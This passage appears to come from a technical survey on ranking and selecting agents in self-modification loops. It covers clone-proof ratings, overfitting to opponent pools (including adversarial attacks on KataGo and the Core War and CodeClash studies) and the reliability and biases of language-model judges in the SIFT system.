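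Maximal lotteries have all three properties because they return probabilities instead of one winner. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) observes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this voting method in a more general form. Lanctot and colleagues add an iterative procedure that removes the versions with a positive probability and repeats the calculation on the rest, which produces a list of tiers. A, B and C would share a tier, and a version that loses to all three would go in the tier below.

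Applied to the example, the methods give these results:

| Method | Each beats the next 70% of the time | With a copy of B | C beats A only 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo or average score | Tie | A first | A first |
| Copeland | Tie | A first | Tie |
| α-Rank, very large α | Tie | A first | Tie |
| Nash averaging, maximal lotteries | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Tie | Tie | A first |

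Ranked pairs and Schulze do best here, because the copy doesn't affect their choice and they still choose A when C barely beats it. However, both choose a winner by disregarding the weakest result, so the winner may still lose to a version ranked below it. If the three margins are nearly equal, chance may decide which result they disregard.

### Clone-proof ratings for language models

Language-model leaderboards have the same problem with duplicate prompts. If a test set contains many duplicates of a prompt that one model handles badly, that model's rating falls even though the duplicates test nothing new.

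*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this on Arena-Hard, the test set mentioned earlier. Adding redundant prompts aimed at the top-ranked model pushed it down the Elo ranking, but didn't change ratings based on an equilibrium in which prompts are also part of the game. Without the redundant prompts, the two rankings were similar, with a few models one or two places apart, so the new method mattered mainly when someone had distorted the test set.

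The guarantee covers only exact redundancy. Near-duplicates shifted the ratings, though the paper describes the decline as graceful. This matters for self-modification because most candidates differ from their parents by a small edit. The results also depend on the type of equilibrium. A variant that linked the choice of model to the choice of prompt put the top three models in a tie, and some ways of selecting a unique equilibrium lost the protection against duplicates.

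*Deviation Ratings* extends clone-proof rating to games with any number of players, including games in which one side's gain isn't the other's loss. Earlier extensions of Nash averaging to such games weren't guaranteed to be clone-proof. With deviation ratings, evaluators can include all their prompts without first deciding which ones test the same skill.

### When a loop needs one winner

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the correct result is a tie. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A would leave the table of results unchanged, so a method that ignores the names has no basis for preferring one version. A builder who needs a single winner must use other information.

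For a game-playing program, using the mixture may make sense. A program that picks A, B or C at random before each game scores 50 percent against each of them, whereas an opponent that knows it will face A can choose C and win 70 percent of the time. Using the mixture requires storing and maintaining three versions. It is of little use for a coding agent, because users bring bugs to fix and don't choose their tasks to defeat a particular version. Success on held-out tasks or running cost is a better way to break the tie.

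The loop can also avoid cycling if it keeps its retired incumbents and tests each candidate against them. If B has replaced C, A beats B but loses to C, so the loop keeps B as the incumbent and A as a possible parent for further edits. If the true win rates are 70 percent, about 25 games per pairing are enough for a typical result to be two standard errors from 50 percent. A weaker cycle, with win rates of 55 percent, needs about 400 games per pairing.

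## How do candidates overfit to the opponents they are tested on?

Retired incumbents make useful opponents, but they all come from the same loop and are likely to share weaknesses. Selection favours whatever beats the opponent pool, so a candidate can overfit by exploiting those weaknesses, which raises its rank without making it any better against other opponents.

A candidate can overfit to its opponents even when the results contain no cycle. Suppose five retired incumbents are all vulnerable to the same opening trick. Candidate X exploits this and wins 90 percent of its contests against them. Candidate Y is stronger in general, and wins 75 percent against them and 60 percent against X. The results are transitive, since Y beats X and both beat the incumbents. But X averages 82 percent over its six opponents and Y only 72.5 percent, so a round robin ranks X first.

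Playing more games against the same opponents doesn't correct this error. Suppose a candidate's win rate against each opponent varies around the rate its general strength would predict, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over five unrelated opponents leaves an error of about 4.5 points, however many games each pairing plays. If a builder picks the top scorer from 20 equally strong candidates, favourable match-ups alone will inflate the winner's score by more than 8 points on average. With 30 unrelated opponents, the inflation falls to about 3.4 points, but 30 near-copies of one opponent are little better than that opponent alone.

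### Progress when both sides change

Researchers in evolutionary computing studied this problem in the 1990s. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) simulated pursuers and evaders controlled by small neural networks that evolved against each other. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The pursuers' success rate stays flat if both sides improve equally fast and falls if the evaders improve faster, even though the pursuers are getting better in both cases.

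Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from earlier generations, a forerunner of the master tournament. A pursuer that catches recent evaders but not older ones has lost skills that its ancestors had. Over 100 generations, testing each generation's best pursuer against the best evaders of its own and all earlier generations takes 5,050 pairings. The results still don't measure how a pursuer would perform against strategies that never appeared in the run.

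In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack (2001) reduced players to numbers, with the higher number winning, so they could compare each player's true quality with its contest results. One failure they describe is loss of gradient. If every candidate loses all its contests, or every candidate wins them all, the scores are equal and provide no basis for selecting among them.

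Candidates can also overfit by focusing too narrowly. In a version of the game where each player has two numbers, the winner is the player with the higher value on the number where they differ most. Players with (10, 0) and (10, 10) both beat one with (4, 4), so selection does nothing to preserve the second number as long as the opponents stay near (4, 4). Against an opponent with (8, 9), however, the (10, 0) player loses, while the (10, 10) player still wins.

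Watson and Pollack call the third failure relativism. If two populations get worse at the same rate, their win rates against each other stay at 50 percent.

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed remedies in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997) and tested them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Their "hall of fame" saves the champion of each generation and tests new players against a sample of past champions as well as current opponents. They also divided the credit for beating an opponent among all the candidates that beat it. If all 20 candidates beat an opponent, each gets a twentieth of a point, whereas the only candidate to beat a difficult opponent gets a full point. This protects unusual skills, but it can also reward a candidate for exploiting one opponent's peculiar weakness.

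### A weak player that beats KataGo

An extreme case of overfitting comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but could not see the network's weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program and had no signal to learn from, so training started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

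The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the training against this defended version produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The paper calls this the cyclic attack, after the shape of the stones, not after cycles of versions. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

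The ring attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Amateurs beat the attacker, but a loop with KataGo as its incumbent would have measured the attacker as about 620 Elo points stronger than KataGo and promoted it.

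The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Overfitting also produced a cycle here, even though cycles become rare among strong players according to the spinning-top argument.

A slightly wider pool of opponents would have shown that the attacker was specialized against KataGo. Without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But people who had learned the attack beat both, so these programs share KataGo's weakness. A pool can therefore be varied enough to reject a specialist and still fail to reveal a weakness that all its members share.

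### Training against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the new network was strong enough to win all 50 test games against the original attacker using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing its total training compute by about half. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different form of the ring attack.

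Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, they attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received over twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the network type caused the fault.

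None of the defences stopped newly trained ring attackers:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

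The 27 percent comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attackers differed in strength and in how much training they received, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Another attacker won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones and then blocked the recapture through the rule against repeating a position. Training it took 6 percent as much computing power as training the network it beat.

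The nine-round experiment comes closest to a loop that keeps past opponents. With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. The final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had already faced. A builder who tested it only against those attackers would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was gone. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5 percent of the final version's computing power, beat it 81 percent of the time at 512 visits. This attacker won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more.

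Past opponents thus protected KataGo against attacks that someone had already found. Finding those attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. A failed attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly poorly against their own opponents, but the final attacker beat those versions of KataGo too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training and that the defences hadn't been any better.

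The vision-transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program is unlikely to explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. They didn't test this explanation directly, and a general limitation of neural networks could also be responsible.

KataGo's ordinary play was still very strong in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, and said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently. But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team had earlier used the ring attack to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. The newspaper describes Shin's play in the deciding game as territorial and doesn't mention a ring attack,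 so the match isn't evidence that the weakness is gone.

### Exploitability in poker

Exploitability measures how much more the best possible opponent could win against a program than against perfect play. A tournament score is an average over the opponents present, so a program can score well and still be highly exploitable if none of them exploits its weaknesses.

In Go, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because there are too many positions. A trained attacker gives a lower bound, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, 2017) gives a lower bound for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that takes less computation. Its attacker knows the program's strategy. After each bet, the attacker updates the probability of every hand the program might hold, then chooses the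 most profitable action on the assumption that nobody will raise again.

This attacker plans much less carefully than a strong poker player, but it is given its opponent's exact strategy. Lisý and Bowling found that leading programs from the annual computer poker competition would lose more to it than by folding every hand, which loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. The programs had looked strong because their competitors were not built to exploit their particular mistakes.

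The method needs access to the program's strategy and, Wang and colleagues note, relies on poker-specific rules of thumb that don't carry over to Go. A good result also wouldn't prove a program safe, because a more thorough attack might find weaknesses that this one misses. Some builders don't need low exploitability. A poker program that will face ordinary players may earn more by exploiting their common mistakes than by playing safely against a perfect opponent. The worst case matters more for a program that screens network traffic for intrusions, because attackers can study it and adapt.

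### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind, in developing AlphaStar, trained opponents specifically to find weaknesses. The training league had three main agents, one for each playable race. Each trained against itself and against saved versions of other league members, playing more games against the opponents that beat it most often.

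The developers trained three "main exploiters" to beat the current main agents. These exploiters did not need to be good in general, only to expose faults that the main agents could then learn to fix. The developers also trained six "league exploiters" to find strategies that beat the whole league. They added copies of both kinds of exploiter to the pool of opponents and periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses.

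The twelve agents each trained for 44 days on the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the agent training went into exploiters that the developers never intended to release. The main agents reached Grandmaster level on the official game server and ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. This is good evidence of general strength, but it doesn't show how often an opponent could beat AlphaStar after studying it as closely as Wang and colleagues studied KataGo. The exploiters also started from networks trained on the same human games as the main agents, so they may have shared some of the main agents' blind spots.

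Both Go papers suggest a league like AlphaStar's as a possible defence for KataGo, but neither tests one.

A self-modification loop can borrow the idea by having one branch propose better agents while another looks for opponents or tasks that defeat the incumbent. The opponents and tasks the second branch finds belong in the pool, but an opponent shouldn't be eligible for promotion just because it beats the incumbent.

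### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured overfitting in programs written by a language model. The programs compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which each program tries to crash the others and be the last one running. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells that treats code and data alike, so a program can overwrite an opponent's instructions or its own.

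GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote new programs and edited existing ones. In each battle, the programs still running at a given step share the points for that step. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. Each evaluation averages the scores from 20 battles with random starting positions.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting programs beat 89.1 percent of the human programs and beat or tied 96.3 percent, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent on average. Only the last figure shows how one promoted program would do, because the first two count the best result that any evolved program got against each human program. A collection of specialists can therefore score well even if each one loses to most opponents.

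The second experiment repeated the search over many rounds. Each round produced a champion, and the next round searched for a program that could beat earlier champions when all of them fought in the same memory. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs, each from a different human-written program, and varied how many past champions served as opponents. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written programs.

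The champions beat or tied more of the human programs as the rounds went on. One champion that the paper highlights beat 80.1 percent of them and beat or tied 84.5 percent. Champions from different runs also performed more and more alike against the human programs, although their code stayed as varied as before. This suggests that the runs were finding similar general strategies instead of separate tricks.

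The paper doesn't state whether the 317 test programs include any of the 96 starting programs. An overlap would hardly affect the result, because each run started from only one human program, so its score could change by at most 1 in 317, or about 0.3 percentage points.

It is less clear how much the past champions contributed. Increasing the number of champions used as opponents from one to ten cut the number of cycles among champions by 77 percent. But generality rose over the rounds at every setting, even when the only opponent was the latest champion. Every search also started with copies of all earlier champions, so new programs could build on old strategies even when they no longer played against them. An experiment that removed old champions from both the starting programs and the opponents would show whether a changing opponent is enough on its own to raise generality.

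The method needs more computation as the pool grows, because a battle against ten past champions involves eleven programs instead of two. Each champion also has less influence on the result, so a new strategy that beats the latest champion may barely raise a program's score if it fails against the other nine. Within each round, Kumar and colleagues preserved variety by keeping the best program for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. When they kept only the single best program, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

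### Which past opponents to use

Ding compared two ways of choosing past opponents in ShuttleArena, the badminton simulator. Both began with the same 3 million training steps against a pool of six saved versions that favoured recent ones. One set of players then continued this way. The other played 70 percent of its rallies against versions from the whole training history (with newer ones somewhat more likely), 20 percent against recent versions, and 10 percent against simple hand-written players.

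Ratings levelled off at around 3 million steps with mostly recent opponents, but kept rising until about 5 or 6 million with the wider selection. Ding repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the averages clearly differed, although individual runs varied. Training against a wider selection requires storing the old versions but no extra rallies. However, it leaves fewer rallies against the newest opponents, which are usually the strongest.

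The ratings come from matches against saved versions of ShuttleArena's own players. Wider sampling improved results against those versions, but Ding did not test the players against independently built opponents. Wider sampling also raised the share of hand-written players from 5 to 10 percent, so old versions may not account for the whole improvement. Ding also compared the players' rallies with professional matches and found them shorter, with more shots near the sidelines, but this comparison covers style and doesn't show how strong the players are.

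### CodeClash and the human ladders

Beating a pool of language models and beating programs written by people can be quite different skills. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models wrote and revised programs for six games, including Core War, poker and RobotRumble, in which programs control robots. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, with 15 rounds per tournament. In each round, both models edited their programs, the programs competed, and the models received the game records before the next round.

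Yang and colleagues also built ladders from 58 human programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, ranking the programs by playing every pair. A model starts with the weakest human program and revises it over seven rounds against each opponent in turn. It moves up if it wins the last round and enough of the seven overall. The main text gives the threshold as a majority, but the formula in the appendix gives it as three.

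The scores below give the highest-ranked human program that each model beat in the best of five attempts:

| Model | Core War, Elo against models | Core War ladder (264) | RobotRumble, Elo against models | RobotRumble ladder (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

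The two rankings place these four models in almost the opposite order, although Yang and colleagues call them "broadly consistent". In each game, only one of the six pairs of models is in the same order in both rankings. In Core War, GPT-5 mini was the weakest of the four against other models but climbed highest on the ladder.

Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, since two unrelated rankings would agree this little about one time in six. Luck within the ladder runs is a less likely explanation, because when Yang and colleagues repeated the runs for three of the models with a different harness, every score was within two places of the original.

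The Core War results against other models are also not entirely consistent. The ratings predict that Claude Sonnet 4.5 will beat GPT-5 in 93 percent of tournaments. But in a separate comparison of these two and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 won the largest share of rounds, about 67 percent, compared with 55 percent for Sonnet. If GPT-5 were ranked first, the ranking against other models would disagree completely with the ladder.

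Overfitting is one possible reason the rankings differ. A model that faces another model for 15 rounds can succeed by countering that opponent's habits, which may not help against human programs. But the rankings could also differ because, on the ladder, a model starts with human code, has half as many rounds per opponent and faces a program that never changes. Some models may be better at improving a working program than at keeping up with a rival.

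Other results from CodeClash suggest that the models were not very good at deliberately exploiting opponents. After losing a round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next one less than a third of the time, compared with 71 percent of rounds overall. Part of this drop is because losses are more common against strong opponents. Seeing the opponent's code didn't reliably help either. Sonnet looked at it in 99.3 percent of rounds and won slightly less often than before, whereas GPT-5 looked in 12.8 percent and won more. A program can still overfit without deliberate analysis if its author keeps whichever changes happen to win.

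The ladder doesn't measure general strength, because each model keeps revising its program and never has to beat an earlier opponent again. A program that beats number 200 might no longer beat number 50. Running each final program, unchanged, against all 264 human programs would reveal this. Ranking the human programs took 34,716 pairings, and this check would add less than 1 percent to that number for each model.

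## Can a language model judge which version is better?

A language-model judge compares two programs by reading their code instead of running them. Its verdicts are predictions, so they are useful only if they agree with later test results.

SIFT, a system Fu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses such predictions to decide which agents to modify and test next. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, but doesn't wait for an agent's benchmark results before modifying that agent.

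### How SIFT works

SIFT uses three language models. In one setup, o3-mini is the coding model that does the benchmark tasks, GPT-5 mini writes the self-modifications, and GPT-5.4 is the judge. Each new agent goes through these steps:

1. The program draws a parent from the archive, and the second model reads the parent's logs and changes its code.
2. The new agent attempts four easy tasks. If it fails this check, the program discards it.
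3. The judge compares the new agent with up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive, one at a time. It sees the full text of every source file that differs between the two, but no benchmark tasks or results. It has to write its reasoning before it ranks them.
4. The program adds the wins and losses to the record of earlier comparisons and refits a Bradley–Terry model to the whole record.
5. The new agent joins a queue for a test on 50 tasks, where agents with better ranks go first. The program keeps producing new agents while the tests run.

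SIFT adds a small number λ of fictitious wins in each direction for every pair of agents, which keeps the strength of an unbeaten agent finite. These wins pull each agent's strength towards the average, and the pull grows with the archive because each agent is paired with more others. If λ were 0.1, an agent in an archive of 30 would have about six fictitious contests alongside its ten real ones.

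The probability of drawing agent i as a parent is

$$P(i) \propto \exp\left(-\alpha r_b(i) - \beta r_a(i) - \eta \ln(1+v_i)\right)$$

where r<sub>b</sub> is the agent's rank by Bradley–Terry strength, r<sub>a</sub> its rank by benchmark accuracy, and v<sub>i</sub> the number of times it has already been a parent. The best rank is 0, and Fu and colleagues set α, β and η to 1. An agent that is first on both lists and has never been a parent has a weight of 1, while one that is second on both has a weight of e<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.14. Once the leader has been a parent seven times, its weight is 1/8, so the second agent becomes slightly more likely to be drawn.

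The program gives an untested agent its parent's accuracy. Two untested children of the same parent therefore differ only in how the judge ranks them and how often the program has already selected them.

One judgement by GPT-5.4 costs $0.044 and takes about 15 seconds of processor time. Writing the modification costs $0.12, so SIFT can produce an agent and compare it with ten others for $0.56, whereas a 50-task Polyglot test costs $6.00.

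### Do the judge's rankings match the test results?

SIFT uses only the order of the strengths, so the judge doesn't have to predict scores. Fu and colleagues tested the judge's ranking on 50 agents from a Polyglot search, using Qwen3-Coder-480B as the judge. When the judge read full source files, its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the agents' accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When it read the original agent's code followed by the chain of edits, the correlation was 0.40. If the scores are normally distributed, the judge put about 75 percent of pairs in the right order with full files and about 64 percent with edits. Fu and colleagues suggest that full files help because the judge doesn't have to reconstruct the final program from its edits.

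With 50 agents, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.5 to 0.8 for the first correlation and from about 0.1 to 0.6 for the second. The real uncertainty is larger because the agents come from one search and many are closely related.

The average accuracy of the archive rose during the search, so the ratings of a judge that simply preferred later versions would also have correlated somewhat with accuracy. One example suggests that the judge did more than favor later versions. In an o3-mini search, one agent gained a tool for running tests and a line of instructions to use it. Its child added a second tool and much more code. The judge gave the parent a strength of 2.37 and the child 1.90. The extra code brought no measurable benefit. Both agents solved 44 percent of the 50 search tasks, and on the full benchmark the parent solved 35.6 percent and the child 33.8 percent. Comparing the judge's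 ranking with a ranking by age would be a better test.

Fu and colleagues also ran SIFT on TerminalBench, a benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks. They tested 20 agents from each of two searches on the full benchmark. The correlation was 0.72 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.71 with the weaker GPT-5. The judges differed more on the agents they rated highest. GPT-5.4 correctly ordered all ten pairs among its top five, while GPT-5 correctly ordered only half, the rate expected from guessing.

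Ten pairs from one search per judge are weak evidence of a difference. A single run on 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so closely matched agents can easily swap places by chance, and even a perfect judge would often appear to get a few pairs wrong. Still, the pattern is plausible, since near-equal agents are the hardest to tell apart. Fu and colleagues suggest using a cheap judge for most comparisons and a stronger one for the leaders.

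Other researchers have found judges useful but less accurate on a harder version of the problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs and asked models which program in each pair would perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for a rule that always picks the more complex program. In a separate analysis of the same pairs, accuracy rose from 56.7 percent with code alone to 61.3 percent when the model also received a written analysis of the data. When models ranked a whole list instead, the correlation was only about 0.23, which supports SIFT's use of pairs.

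The latest models do better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), five models predicted how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the actual results (an R² of 0.49), close to the best figures for SIFT. Under a simple normal model, the change it ranks highest improves on the average change by about 70 percent as much as the best change does.

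The task in that experiment was easier than SIFT's in one respect, because half of the changes were meant to make the program worse, whereas a self-modification loop proposes only changes meant to help. Accuracy also varied between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another, so a judge that ranks agents well on one benchmark may not do so on the next. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't replace running them.

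### The top score or the judge's favourite?

The TerminalBench search also produced a case where the judge and the test scores disagreed about the best agent. During the search, each agent was scored on a fixed sample of 50 tasks. Fu and colleagues then ran the leading agents three times on all 89:

| Agent | Search score | Average on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
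| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |
| Top scorer of the same search | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Top scorer of a search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |

A score of 19 out of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or more than three tasks, so a lead of one task is no reason to prefer an agent. Selection bias makes the top score even less informative. If 20 agents were all as good as the starting agent, the best score would be about 20 out of 50 through luck alone. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because luck hardly affects very easy or very hard tasks, but a best score of 19 is still weak evidence of any improvement.

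The judge had no access to the scores, so an agent's luck on the 50 tasks couldn't directly affect the verdicts. On the full benchmark, the agent it preferred scored 8.6 points higher than the agent with the best score on those 50 tasks. That gap is about two standard errors if every attempt counts as an independent trial, but this estimate is rough because each agent attempted the same tasks three times.

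The judge's explanations also included a reason for the top scorer's poor result. Its main new feature was a verifier that checked the agent's work and let the agent try again, but this depended on a setting that was off by default. The judge wrote, based on the code, that the feature "likely does nothing on default runs". It also pointed out that a rewritten command-line tool opened a new shell for every command, although the tool was described as preserving the state of the old one. The version the judge preferred kept its shell open between commands, set time limits and properly cleaned up finished processes.

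Fu and colleagues write that no benchmark score could have revealed this fault. A score can't identify a disabled feature, but the repeated runs showed that the agent was no better than the one it started from. So a builder without a judge could have avoided promoting it by retesting the leading agents.

SIFT's published algorithm returns the agent with the highest measured accuracy. In this search, it would have returned the agent that scored 28.1 percent. This result supports using the judge, or new tests, in the final choice as well as during the search.

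Judges sometimes miss faults of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges overrate code with neat structure, conventional names and helpful comments, and underrate defects that appear only when the code runs. In one case, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to work that a human reviewer scored 2. The paper also warns that judges tend to invent a justification afterwards if they give the score first. SIFT's prompt avoids this by asking for the reasoning first.

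### SIFT with and without a judge

On Polyglot, with o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT's best agent solved 35.1 percent of the 225 tasks with a GPT-5.4 judge and 29.8 percent without a judge. The difference is 12 tasks, or a little over one standard error. Three more searches with the judge gave results between 32.0 and 35.6 percent, so all four beat the search without one. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but only one search was run without a judge, so how much such searches vary is unknown. Dropping the penalty for frequently used parents had almost as large an effect, reducing the result to 30.1 percent.

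SIFT also beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7 percent with far fewer new agents. However, the two systems used different models to write the modifications, and SIFT without a judge came within a point of the same score. Across five searches, most of the time SIFT saved came from producing and testing agents in parallel. It saved some more by building on agents that the judge had ranked but the benchmark had not yet tested.

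The cost of the o3-mini search is uncertain because the paper gives two accounts of it. The main text describes up to 30 steps, 42 processor hours, less than 5 hours of elapsed time and $150 in model fees. The table of resource use lists 20 steps, 59 processor hours, 2.1 hours and $86.80, including $15.70 for the judge. That $15.70 is hard to reconcile with $0.044 per judgement, since ten comparisons for each of 20 agents would cost only $8.80.

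With Qwen3-Coder-30B as the coding model, SIFT reached 31.1 percent accuracy using 224 processor hours. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform, reached 30.5 percent using 347 hours. The two accuracies differ by one or two tasks, so the result is evidence that SIFT needs less processor time but not that it produces a better agent.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Fu and colleagues compared the judge's two favourite agents with the two top scorers from a search without a judge. Their averages include the search scores, which helped determine which agents the search without a judge selected. Over just the three later runs of each agent, the judge's favourites average 51.4 percent and the others 46.7 percent, again a difference of only a little over one standard error.

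In the same search, the judge chose an agent that averaged 49.4 percent in later runs over one that averaged 53.3 percent. It flagged a risk that the second agent's method for repairing malformed edits might put an edit in the wrong place without warning. Fu and colleagues report that the judge generally favoured conservative changes over added mechanisms. This preference can prevent bugs, but it can also steer the search away from ambitious improvements.

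### Who judges the strongest model?

In SIFT's best searches, the judge is a stronger model than the one that does the tasks. This can help builders improve a cheap model, but it limits what the results show about a system that improves itself, because no stronger judge is available for the strongest model.

Two of the Polyglot searches come closer to that situation because the judge was the same model that wrote the modifications, though a different model did the tasks. With GPT-5 mini in both roles and o3-mini doing the tasks, the best agent scored 31.6 percent, only four tasks more than without a judge. With Qwen3-Coder-480B in both roles and its 30-billion-parameter relative doing the tasks, the score was 31.1 percent, but there was no matching search without a judge. Replacing that judge with GPT-5.4 raised the score to 32.0 percent, a gain of only two tasks. Fu and colleagues leave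 open whether the coding model could judge its own agents.

### Order effects

Language models sometimes change their verdict when the two candidates are shown in the opposite order. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 26 models chose between a correct and an incorrect piece of code or unit test without running either. Swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second position on all three kinds of task, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first on one kind and the second on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge at 82 percent, was the least affected.

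*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found gaps of 8 to 24 percentage points between judges' overall accuracy and their accuracy when a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders. Some of this gap comes from random error rather than a preference for one position. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right half the time overall and a quarter of the time in both orders, a gap of 25 points.

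*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias directly by having models judge each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's win rate was from 50 percent. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, the judge in SIFT's strongest searches, had a bias of at least 5 points, although the researchers had predicted it would be lower.

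With a position bias of 5 percentage points, an agent in the favoured position would win 55 percent of its comparisons against equally good agents. If every new agent took that position, each would gain about half a win over ten comparisons, and the ranking would be biased towards recent agents. Assigning positions at random would make the effect random noise instead of a consistent advantage for new agents.

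Fu and colleagues tested for order effects using Qwen3-Coder-480B on the same Polyglot agents. Judging each pair in both orders changed the correlation from 0.68 to 0.67 with full files and from 0.40 to 0.43 with edits, but roughly doubled the cost, so they judge each pair once. Order had little effect on that judge's overall ranking, but the test doesn't show how often individual verdicts changed, and it doesn't cover GPT-5.4. In two checks in *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents side by side, swapping the order never changed which agent was ahead on average.

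Individual verdicts matter more when the judge chooses between two finalists. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped were correct 60 to 69 percent of the time. When the swap changed the verdict, the original verdict was correct 47 to 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A builder can therefore have the model judge each pair in both orders and record a changed verdict as a draw. With GPT-5.4, this would raise the cost of ten comparisons to 88 cents, about 15 percent of the price of a 50-task test.

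### Preference for a model's own work

Many studies have found that model judges favour text from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored conversations in which models handled customer complaints, and every judge favoured its own family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

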